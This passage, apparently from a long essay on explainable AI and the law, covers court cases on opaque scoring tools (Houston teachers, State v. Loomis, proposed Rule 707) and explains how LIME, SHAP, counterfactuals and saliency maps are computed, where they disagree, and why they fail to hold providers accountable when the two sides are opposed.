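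The judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial but did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. He reasoned that if a public body adopts a secret method that is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy without forcing disclosure of the method. The district settled that October, before trial, and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on ratings the teachers could not verify.

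This is the strictest standard in these cases, because it requires that the teacher be able to detect an error, which a summary of the main reasons might not allow. But the judge rejected the teachers' claim that the ratings were too inaccurate to use at all, since the Constitution requires only that a policy have a rational connection to its purpose. The ruling was also preliminary and came from a trial court, so it binds no other court.

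A year earlier, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had been more willing to accept secrecy. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The report prepared for his sentencing included his scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool that Rudin criticised. He scored as high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not show the scores were inaccurate, because the company behind COMPAS would not disclose how it weighed the factors.

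In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the court unanimously rejected this argument. It noted that Loomis could check his own answers to the questionnaire and the public records of his criminal history. It let judges keep using COMPAS, provided that the score does not decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that the judge gives other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report containing COMPAS scores must also carry written warnings, including that the company keeps its method secret, that nobody had yet validated the scores on people in Wisconsin, and that some studies suggest the scores may wrongly rate minority offenders as high-risk.

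Checking the inputs is useful because a form with more than a hundred entries is quite likely to contain a mistake, but it would not reveal a bug in the program or a factor that was given too much weight. A judge can learn from the warnings that caution is needed, but not how much. A judge who reads that the score might be unreliable for minority offenders cannot tell whether it was unreliable for this defendant, and may ignore either the warning or the score.

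The two courts differed partly because a teacher in Houston could lose a job over the rating, while the judge in Loomis's case said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. That claim is difficult to test, because a defendant cannot have the same judge decide the sentence again without having seen the scores.

### Machine output as trial evidence

In the cases above, an official used a model to reach a decision. A party to a trial can also offer a model's output as evidence, for example to show that a voice on a recording belongs to the defendant. If a witness identified the voice instead, the other side's lawyer could cross-examine them to test whether they heard it clearly, remember it correctly, are telling the truth, and mean what the jury takes them to mean.

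A lawyer can't put such questions to a program. The analyst who ran it can confirm which file went in and which number came out, but often can't explain the result. The law professor Andrea Roth argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that machines can have faults comparable to a witness's, even though they don't lie. A program's designers may have built in assumptions that favour one side, and the program may report a result with far more precision than its data support. Roth suggested safeguards in place of an oath and cross-examination, such as letting the opposing party test the program before trial.

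The ordinary rules of evidence do little to help. American courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true, but the rule covers only statements by people. In 2015 a federal appeals court heard the case of a man who said border agents had arrested him in Mexico. The prosecution showed a satellite image on which Google Earth had marked the coordinates of the arrest. The court held that a marker the program placed automatically was not hearsay, because no person had made the statement. The party offering such evidence must still show that the process works, but the judge may require little proof.

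DNA software mostly applies formulas that experts wrote, so it is not a learned model in the usual sense, but it raises the same difficulty. In a New York murder case, one program gave an inconclusive result for the defendant, Oral Hillary, while another linked him to DNA found on the victim. The judge excluded the second result in 2016 because the local laboratory had not properly validated the program, and later acquitted Hillary. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered a DNA software company to let the defence's experts examine its source code, under an order protecting the company's secrets.

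A proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would set a common standard. It covers "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert witness, and that would have to meet the standard for expert testimony if a witness gave it. A judge could admit such evidence only if it satisfied the four requirements of Rule 702, the existing rule on experts:

- It will help the jury or judge to decide a question of fact.
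- It rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
- Those methods have been applied reliably to the facts of the case.

The draft exempts the output of "simple scientific instruments", such as a thermometer. Under the explanatory note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the kind of people involved in the case, and whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances. In the voice example, a program tested only on clear studio recordings might fail if the evidence was a call recorded over a bad phone line.

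The federal judiciary's advisory committee published the draft in August 2025, over the Department of Justice's objection, and took comments until 16 February 2026. The rule is not in force and could not take effect before December 2027, because changes to the federal rules have to go through several more bodies, including the Supreme Court and Congress.

The proposal would close a loophole that currently lets a party avoid the test for expert testimony by offering a program's output without an expert. It would not require anyone to explain an output. A judge could admit the voice match because the program had an excellent record on similar recordings, even if nobody knew which features of the voice had mattered. That record may be enough for many purposes, but it can't show whether the program made one of its rare mistakes in this case, and the proposal gives the opposing party no right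 to run the software to check.

### How the rules compare

Each of these rules enforces only some of the five tests for an explanation.

| Rule | Who receives what | When | Tests enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet* | The person: how the decision used their data | On request, normally within a month | Faithful; answers the question; checkable through an authority or court |
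| AI Act, Article 86 | The person: the model's role and the main elements of the decision | On request, after the decision | Answers the question; covers part of the chain |
| US credit notices | The applicant: the principal reasons | Normally within 30 days of a completed application | Faithful; answers the question |
| *Houston* | The teacher: enough detail to find an error | Before dismissal | Checkable |
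| *Loomis* | The defendant: inputs and scores; the judge: warnings | Before sentencing | Checkable for inputs only |
| Proposed Rule 707 | The trial judge: proof of reliability | Before admitting the evidence | None directly |

None of the rules includes a direct test of whether an explanation reflects what people knew at the time. CK was still waiting for her explanation more than five years after she had won in court, and by then the agency might have changed its model or corrected her data. The agency can explain the procedure "actually applied" only if it kept the old version. The AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems would help, but they have been postponed until December 2027.

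### Deeks and the case for leaving it to judges

The law professor Ashley Deeks predicted much of this in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Deeks argued that judges would encounter machine learning models in many kinds of case, should ask for explanations, and were well placed to work out case by case what a good explanation is. A judge reviewing an agency's policy needs to know how its model works in general, whereas a defendant needs to know what produced a particular score. A single statutory definition that suited both would be hard to write and might be out of date within a few years, but judges can adjust the requirement to the audience and to the methods available at the time. Their demands also give developers a reason to build better methods. Deeks warned that if judges stay silent, the companies that make the models will decide what counts as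 an explanation.

The European credit cases support this account, even though they began with a statute. The GDPR supplied six vague words, and judges worked out from actual disputes that a score can count as a decision, that disclosing a formula does not explain the decision, and that a counterfactual might. Legislators probably could not have written all of this in advance.

*Loomis* shows that judges may also demand too little. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS was a serious problem in the case. A court that doesn't understand a model can't easily tell which explanation to ask for, and other courts may then follow its decision for years. Developing the law case by case is also slow, and it depends on people who know a model affected them and can afford to sue. Even a successful case may produce no precedent, as when Houston settled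 with its teachers.

The method works least well for military decisions, because courts often refuse to hear the cases. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles, saying it was connected to Osama bin Laden and chemical weapons. The owners denied this and sued. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case without examining the evidence, holding that the decision to attack was a political question that courts cannot review. If a model had selected the factory as a target, the owners could not have had a court examine how the model worked.

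## How post-hoc explanations are computed and how accurate they are

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau left open whether LIME and SHAP are accurate enough for a lender's notice. Both methods produce feature attributions, which assign each input a number for its contribution to the output. Other methods produce counterfactuals or heatmaps. These explanations describe slightly different things, so a reader can draw a false conclusion from a correct calculation.

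The toy model is small enough to try every combination of inputs. The building has both a database listing (A) and recent vehicle sightings (B), and scored 0.9. It would have scored 0.7 with only the listing, 0.2 with only the sightings, and 0.1 with neither.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which treats the model as a sealed box. A program alters the case many times, watches the score, and fits a simple formula to the results:

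1. The analyst divides the case into components a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of a picture. Each component counts as 1 if present and 0 if removed.
2. The program removes random sets of components and runs the model *f* on each altered case *z*.
3. It gives each altered case a weight that shrinks with its distance *D* from the original: π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²). The analyst chooses the width σ.
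4. It looks for a linear formula *g*, with only a few components, that makes the weighted error Σ π(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² as small as possible.

The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. In the toy model there are only four versions of the building, so the program can try them all. If all four have equal weight, the best fit is 0.075 + 0.65A + 0.15B, which is off by 0.025 for every version. For example, it gives the building itself 0.875 instead of 0.9. No linear formula fits better with these weights, because vehicles add 0.2 to the score of a listed building but only 0.1 to that of an unlisted one, and a linear formula must use one number for both. If the weight falls to 0.37 for a version with one change and 0.14 for a version with two, the best fit becomes roughly 0.05 + 0.67A + 0.17B. This is more accurate for the building itself and less accurate for the version with neither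 input.

With hundreds of components, the program can try only a tiny fraction of the combinations, so two runs may produce different explanations of the same output. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this source of uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged other limits. A model may curve so sharply that no linear formula fits it even near the case, though the program can measure and report the fit. Some outputs also depend on a property of the whole input rather than on any component. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", removing patches one by one will not reveal that the colour of the whole picture was responsible.

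To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained models to classify book and DVD reviews, limiting each model to ten words per review so that they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of those words. But the models were logistic regressions and decision trees, which a person could have interpreted without LIME. The same test doesn't work for a large neural network because nobody has a list of the inputs that mattered.

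### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to divide a model's output among its inputs and called the result SHAP. The share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ (|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where M is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out *i*, and v(S) is the output the model would be expected to give if only the inputs in S were known. Put more simply, the program starts from a reference case, adds the inputs one at a time, and notes how much each one changes the output. It repeats this for every possible order and takes the average.

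The reference is a building with neither input, which scores 0.1. If the listing is added first, it raises the score to 0.7, and the vehicles then add 0.2. If the vehicles are added first, they add 0.1, and the listing then adds 0.7. The average contribution is 0.65 for the listing and 0.15 for the vehicles, which add up to the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions. The attributions add up to the output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. Shapley values are unique in this way only once somebody has defined what it means for an input to be missing.

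If the analyst instead uses a listed building without vehicles as the reference, the listing gets 0, because both buildings are listed, and the vehicle sightings get 0.20. Someone who saw only these numbers would think the sightings were the only reason for the score. The calculation correctly explains why this building scored higher than a listed building without vehicles, but it doesn't explain why it scored higher than an ordinary house.

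The reversal also happens with less extreme references. In practice, SHAP usually compares a case with the average of a reference group. If the group is the army's existing target file, in which 90% of buildings have a listing and 10% have vehicles, independently of each other, SHAP gives the listing 0.07 and the vehicles 0.18. If the group is the whole city, where both are rare, the listing again scores much higher than the vehicles. The choice of reference group determines which reason ranks first, so an interested party could pick the group that favors the reason it prefers.

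An officer might also mistakenly subtract the listing's Shapley value from the score to work out what the score would have been without the listing. That gives 0.9 − 0.65 = 0.25, but the model would have given 0.2. The additive formula behind the Shapley values, 0.1 + 0.65A + 0.15B, is exact for the building and for the reference, but off by 0.05 for the two versions with only one of the two features.

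The explanation also depends on whether the program explains the score or the flag. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note that people normally apply SHAP to the score, even when a threshold turns that score into a decision. In the toy model, this gives the vehicles some credit for a flag they could never change. If SHAP explains the flag instead, with "neither" as the reference, it gives all the credit to the listing.

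Calculating Shapley values exactly is impractical for a model with many inputs, so Lundberg and Lee offered approximations. One of these, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear formula much as LIME does, but uses weights that make the coefficients Shapley values.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation does not divide up the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed searching for an altered case *x*′ that makes the following as small as possible:

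λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *y*′ is the output the person would have preferred, and *d* measures how far the altered case is from the real one. The program keeps raising λ until the output is close enough to *y*′.

For the toy building, the search is quick. If the vehicles are removed, the model's output is 0.7 and it still flags the building. If the listing is removed, the output is 0.2 and the building is no longer flagged. Removing both is a larger change than necessary. The explanation is therefore "without the listing, the model would not have flagged this building", and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model once without the listing.

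This method needs no reference group, but somebody still has to choose the distance *d*. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance test score, then calculated what inputs would have given each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3. With plain distances, the answer was a grade average of 8.4, which no student could have, and a test score of 20.6. When they adjusted the distances for how widely each input normally varies, the answer was a grade average of 2.9 and a test score of 34.1.

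For black students, the counterfactuals changed the student's race to white, which is evidence that the network used race. But even if a counterfactual leaves race unchanged, race may still have affected the output, just as the vehicles added 0.2 to the building's score without appearing in its counterfactual.

Counterfactual explanations work poorly on images. Changing many pixels by amounts a person can barely see is often enough to change a network's label, so the nearest counterfactual to a photograph of a tank might look like the same photograph. Wachter and colleagues thought counterfactuals could not reliably explain image classifications until researchers had better ways to describe what makes an image realistic.

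### Heatmaps over images

Heatmaps are the usual alternative for pictures. The simplest kind shows the gradient, ∂*S*/∂*x*, which is how fast the score *S* for a label would change if a pixel *x* became slightly brighter. Integrated Gradients adds up these gradients while the program fades the picture in from a reference *x̄*, often a black image:

(*x* − *x̄*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x̄* + α(*x* − *x̄*))/∂*x* dα

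Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, worked with larger regions. The late layers of an image network contain many small grids, called feature maps, each of which records where in the picture some learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM uses them as follows:

1. For each feature map *A*ᵏ, the program calculates how much the label's score *y* would change with each cell, and averages over the Z cells: αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ.
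2. It adds up the maps using these weights and sets negative results to zero: *L* = max(0, Σ αₖ*A*ᵏ).
3. It stretches the result, a grid of 14 by 14 cells in some common networks, over the picture.

The formula 0.1 + 0.6A + 0.1B + 0.1AB, where A is the listing and B is the vehicles, reproduces the toy model's table and also allows values between 0 and 1, so it has a gradient. At the building, the gradient is 0.7 for the listing and 0.2 for the vehicles. Integrated Gradients, starting from "neither", gives 0.65 and 0.15.

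| Method | What the building is compared with | Listing (A) | Vehicles (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear fit, equal weights | All four versions | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Linear fit, near versions count more | All four versions | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Shapley values | Neither input | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Shapley values | Listing only | 0 | 0.20 |
| SHAP | Target file, 90% listed | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Gradient | The same building, very slightly changed | 0.70 | 0.20 |
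| Integrated Gradients | Neither input | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Counterfactual | Nearest unflagged version | Removing it clears the building (0.2) | Removing it does not (0.7) |

Every row is a correct calculation, and none of them shows whether the listing was true.

### Heatmaps that ignore the model

A heatmap can look convincing because it outlines the object a person expects to see. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depended on the network at all. They replaced the learned weights of trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. By the end no learned weights remained, so a map that explained what the network had learned should have changed completely.

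Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed as the network's layers became random. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced practically the same map throughout, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had become random, but the signs of the attributions, which separate evidence for a label from evidence against it, soon bore no relation to those in the original map.

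In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the label, and an analyst could also have mistaken the Integrated Gradients maps for legitimate ones.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that sanity check results depend on the task. When the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Its original failure still proves that a plausible map is not evidence of a faithful one, but not that the method is always useless. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a newer kind of image network, and the maps changed as they should. A map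 that passes can still misrepresent what the network's weights do, because the test checks only whether the map depends on them.

Rudin objects that heatmaps explaining different labels for the same image can look essentially the same. In a photograph of a Siberian husky, the heatmap of evidence for "husky" looks much like the one for "transverse flute". Developers who publish only the map for the correct label hide this problem. Some methods are more prone to it than others. Selvaraju and colleagues showed that, for a picture containing a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlights the cat when asked about "cat" and the dog when asked about "dog", whereas Guided Backpropagation produces nearly identical maps for the two labels.

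Grad-CAM also has the deeper limitation Rudin describes, which is that it shows which parts of an image influenced the network's output but not how the network used them. If a map highlights a truck in drone footage, the network may have responded to a rocket launcher on the back, the truck's colour, or its shadow. The difference would matter a great deal to a board of inquiry.

### When methods disagree

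Agreement between explanation methods would be somewhat reassuring. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), however, 21 of 25 data scientists who used such methods at work said they often ran into conflicting explanations. They considered explanations to conflict when the methods named different top inputs, ranked them differently, or disagreed about whether an input had counted for or against the result.

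Krishna and colleagues then measured how often explanation methods disagree, using six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS records with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, where every word is an input, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when both worked with patches (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but two gradient methods that worked with single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

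Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 25 practitioners and researchers. In 86% of the responses, participants either relied on a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. A defendant whose lawyer received two conflicting explanations would be no better able to choose between them.

Some of these conflicts are not real. The toy table gives the listing both 0.65 and 0, and neither number is an error. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a disagreement is meaningful only if the methods explain the same output, use the same reference, and treat missing inputs the same way. Analysts should check these points, then confirm that neither method stopped sampling too early, before reporting a disagreement. This is better than picking a favourite method, and it explains away many of the conflicts that Krishna and colleagues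 counted. But the analyst still has to decide which reference is right, which mathematics cannot settle.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) tried another remedy, training models so that explanation methods agree about them. But two methods can agree and both be misleading. Training this way may be sensible for a new model, but it can't help explain why an existing model flagged a building.

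### The impossibility theorem

Settling on a single method would end the disagreement, but it would not make that method reliable. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for a large family of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, nobody can count on the attributions to reveal how a model behaves near a case without further assumptions about the model. The family has two defining properties:

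- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over the reference group.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the attribution it would have had if its function were the whole model.

Suppose someone wants to use an attribution to find out how the model behaves near the case, for example whether the score rises or falls as an input increases. Let the sensitivity be the chance of recognising a rising model and the specificity the chance of recognising a falling one, each taken for the model that is hardest to recognise. The theorem holds that

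specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. No rule for reading the attribution can guarantee anything better.

An attribution method that satisfies completeness can give the same result for two models that behave in opposite ways around an input. Suppose a model scores buildings by the number of vehicles outside, and a building with ten vehicles scores 0.5. Because the model has only one input, completeness requires that input's attribution to equal 0.5 minus the average score in the reference group. If that average is also 0.5, the attribution is 0. Now suppose one model's score rises from 0.4 at nine vehicles to 0.6 at eleven, while another's falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Adjusting the scores of buildings with far more or far fewer vehicles can make the average 0.5 for both models. The attribution is then 0 for both, although both use the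 vehicle count and respond to it in opposite ways around ten vehicles. The same construction works for models with many inputs, because linearity allows a model that depends on only one of them.

The theorem applies only when inputs can take more than a few values, so it doesn't cover the toy model's two yes/no inputs. It also requires a class of models flexible enough to bend in this way, such as neural networks but not linear models. It concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish whether real networks behave this way.

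Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They then used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

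A Shapley value correctly divides the difference between one case and an average, but it is a mistake to read it as a prediction of what would happen if an input changed. Anyone with access to the model can get that prediction by changing the input and running the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that for ten inputs and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a small sensitivity more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. A developer can easily run this test, but the owner of a flagged building cannot, because they have no access to the model.

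### What newer work has confirmed and repaired

Bilodeau's theorem is about attributions, so it does not apply to counterfactuals. In the November 2026 version of their paper, Günther and colleagues examined counterfactuals, gradients, SHAP, and "anchors", which are rules such as "most buildings like this one get the same label". They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on other cases that the model's output on the explained case does not rule out by itself. In their ordinary form, none of these methods is informative if the reader knows only that the model belongs to some very flexible class, such as decision trees of unlimited depth. Collecting explanations of many cases does not help, because a flexible enough model can fit all of them and still give any outputs on other cases.

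Counterfactuals do reveal something about a model, but how much depends on how many values its inputs can take. In the toy model, "without the listing, no flag" reveals one row of a four-row table. If inputs can take any value, a counterfactual reveals the output at only one of infinitely many points. A credit agency could truthfully tell an applicant that two more years at the same address would have been enough, even if two years and a month would not have been.

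Günther and colleagues also found conditions under which explanations are informative. For any of the models they studied, a counterfactual is informative if it is provably the nearest one, because then every smaller change leaves the decision as it was. Commercial and academic programs usually search for counterfactuals by trial and error and don't prove that the result is the nearest. The other methods become informative when the reader knows that the model is simple, for example that its trees have limited depth or its output changes only gradually. This supports Rudin's preference for simple models, but it is a weaker conclusion, because a model whose output changes gradually may still be unreadable. The results cover tables of data, not images or text, and concern what a reader can conclude with certainty. A reader who accepts probable conclusions might learn more.

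*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly related, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable when developers retrain the model, and complete, meaning it never declares a tie. If two inputs carry much the same information, training can produce two equally good models that each rely mainly on a different input. A faithful ranking must put a different input first for each model, so it cannot stay the same after retraining.

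One example is a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. If the model is trained twenty times on the same data, each factor could rank as the main one in about half the runs. A survey of 77 public datasets found unstable rankings in 68% of them. A lender could therefore give a refused applicant a different main reason just because the random numbers used in training changed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also concludes that even a faithful explanation can be arbitrary.

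Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 separately trained models, which brings the rate of reversals below 1% but means reporting some inputs as tied. This suits a developer who wants to know which inputs matter in general. It does not suit a board of inquiry, because the officer acted on the output of one model and the army never used the others. The instability between models gives the board a reason to insist on examining the exact version that ran. If the army kept only the training data and retrained the model, even a perfectly accurate explanation of the new model could name the wrong input for the old one.

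Some of the instability in explanations also comes from the decision itself. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that if a tiny change in the input can make a model's output jump, any explanation that follows the model closely must also jump. If a decision threshold falls between scores of 0.59 and 0.61, smoothing the explanation would only hide how close the decision was.

### Finding faults during development

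These limits matter much less to a developer, who can treat an explanation as a lead and test it. In an early example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of messages not used in training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with the writers' beliefs. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the program's accuracy was only 57%. A version trained without many of these misleading words did worse on the original messages, at 89%, but better on the web pages, at 69%, so a developer who compared the two only on the original messages would have chosen the one that did worse on the web pages.

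In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on twenty photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to label any snowy picture "wolf". They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and 12 mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using. After the students saw which parts of the pictures LIME highlighted, 25 mentioned snow, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three.

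A fault like this affects many pictures, so an explanation that is wrong about some of them can still expose it, and a false lead wastes only a little of the developer's time. The developer also has the model and can make new test cases. If a heatmap suggests that a network recognises missile launchers by the cleared ground around them, the developer can test the network on pictures of launchers in a forest and of empty cleared ground.

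## Whether post-hoc explanations suffice when the two sides are opposed

A developer looking for faults has the model and wants to know the truth about it. A person refused a loan doesn't have the model, and the bank that explains the refusal would usually rather they did not challenge it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, build their case on this difference. They call a context cooperative if everyone involved wants the same thing, as when a company works with doctors on software that detects skin cancer. A context is adversarial if the provider of an explanation and its recipient have opposing interests, as in loan refusals, university admissions and bail decisions. In outline, they argue:

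1. People mostly demand legal explanations from someone whose interests oppose their own.
2. Many different explanations of one output are defensible, and none is uniquely correct.
3. The provider chooses among them.
4. The recipient cannot tell which is right.
5. The explanation therefore does not hold the provider to account.

Researchers have shown that explanations can be deliberately manipulated, but the argument also applies to an honest provider who uses standard methods and reports the results accurately.

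### More than a hundred answers per person

The evidence for the second and third premises comes from small experiments on public data. Bordt and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, using twelve facts about them, and then explained one person's prediction with four methods. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to age, while a counterfactual method attributed the largest share to capital gains. On German credit records with twenty inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. A bank that owes an applicant one explanation could pick one about savings and leave out one about a personal characteristic.

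The provider also chooses the model. On diabetes records, a linear model and a random forest made the same prediction for 94% of patients, yet SHAP explained their predictions differently even for a patient on whom they agreed. In another test, SHAP explanations of a model that recognised breast cancer with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a model trained on random labels. This supports the fourth premise, because a reader of those explanations could not have told whether the model had learned anything.

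Some of these disagreements arise because the methods answer different questions. Bordt and colleagues accept this but say it supports their argument, because the provider chooses which question to answer. Their experiments show that providers have this freedom, but not that any bank has abused it.

### How far the interests conflict

The first premise, that the two sides are opposed, is open to question. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study that asked experts what the GDPR requires of explanations, some experts saw conflicts "in many dimensions" between the business and its customer, but slightly more saw none. A bank may also want to find errors that make it lose good customers.

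Whether a post-hoc explanation suffices depends on what the recipient wants to do with it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) separates recourse, which means getting a better decision next time, from contesting a past decision. Recourse is cooperative because a bank has no reason to hide what would make an applicant creditworthy, whereas contesting is adversarial because the applicant is looking for the bank's mistake. An applicant seeking recourse needs to know about things they can change, such as debt, but one trying to prove discrimination needs to know about things they mostly can't, such as race or age.

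The threat of punishment could give an unwilling provider a reason to be honest. A lender in the United States can already be sued for giving false reasons. But this deters false explanations, not selective ones. In Huang and Grote's example, an employer's model would have accepted a man called Kenji if he had either had one more year of experience or been white. An employer who mentions only the experience has told the truth. So the first premise holds for people who want to contest a decision, and the law against false reasons is not enough for them.

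### Fixing the method in advance

Regulators could require every lender to explain its decisions using the same method and the same reference group. American lenders, for example, could no longer choose which group to compare an applicant with. Notices from different lenders would also become comparable.

Fixing the explanation method would reduce flexibility, because each method answers only one kind of question. If the rule asked for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, Kenji would hear about his experience and never about his race. A regulator could add compulsory questions about race, sex and other protected characteristics, but Huang and Grote point out that these would have to cover combinations too. A model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Three yes/no characteristics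 give seven combinations to check, and ten give 1,023. A computer could check these quickly, but only if the characteristics are among the model's inputs. The lender could also still choose the model, and in the diabetes experiment the choice of model was enough to change the explanations.

Günther and colleagues suggest supplementing explanations with information about how stable the model is. For instance, a lender might guarantee that changing the applicant's time at their address by less than a year would not have altered the decision. The applicant would learn more from this than from a single counterfactual, but would have to trust the guarantee or find someone who could check it.

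### Giving an expert the model

Courts could instead let an independent expert examine the model, as EU courts can when a company claims a trade secret. Bordt and colleagues argue that an expert who can run the model should ignore the provider's explanation, which the provider chose, and test the model directly. The expert can then design tests to find what the provider would rather not show. Even an expert with the source code and training data could not certify a single explanation as correct, because the only agreed standard is consistency with the model.

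This is mostly right, but calling the explanations useless at that point goes too far. An expert cannot try every possible case on a large model, and an explanation gives them a specific claim to test first. If the claim is false, the court also learns something about the provider. Still, this reply depends on access to the model, which the original argument said was missing. That access takes substantial resources, and Bordt and colleagues doubt that an examiner with limited staff could re-create a system built by a large team.

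In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) offers some evidence that access matters. Stewart collected 168 legal disputes from 2012 to 2025 about algorithmic decisions and recorded how much evidence the challengers had obtained. Among the disputes that had ended, challengers without access won 1 of 11, and those with at least partial access won 101 of 109. Stewart warns that this does not prove access caused the wins, since people tend to pursue cases they can win. The access categories also partly overlap with the outcome. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people who can do that probably have stronger cases.

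In 2023 the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law won a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup, whose software had filtered out older applicants. The agency compared the software's outputs across applicants and did not need an explanation of any single rejection. All six challenges to online platforms in the collection failed despite full access, because a federal statute shielded the platforms from liability.

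### Letting the person rerun it

The people affected could also rerun the model themselves. Huang and Grote propose allowing them a limited number of their own "what if" questions, and Stewart proposes a similar right that people could use before going to court, without seeing the model's internals. The provider would then lose the choice described in the third premise, and people could use knowledge that only they have. For example, Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder, could have asked whether a better personality-test result would have got him an interview, and used his past job reports to show that the condition had not affected his work.

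Letting applicants question the model by rerunning it has drawbacks for both sides. Someone who asked enough questions could reconstruct the model or infer other people's data from it, so providers would have to limit how many they allow. Some applicants would learn to game the model, and Huang and Grote expect this to favour people who are already privileged. Others would not know what to ask, and would need case workers with legal and statistical training. Somebody independent would also have to confirm that the model being questioned is the version that made the decision. Rerunning the model can also uncover only so much, because, as *Record Sufficiency* (2026) observes, nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never recorded.

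Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that a true counterfactual is usually not enough to overturn a decision. Suppose LIME indicates that an applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. This looks like a mistake in the model, but they prove that even if it is one, it shows only that the model is inaccurate somewhere near her case. Most models are inaccurate somewhere, and the refusal itself may have been correct. They reach a similar result for counterfactuals that conflict with the intuition that similar people should get the same decision.

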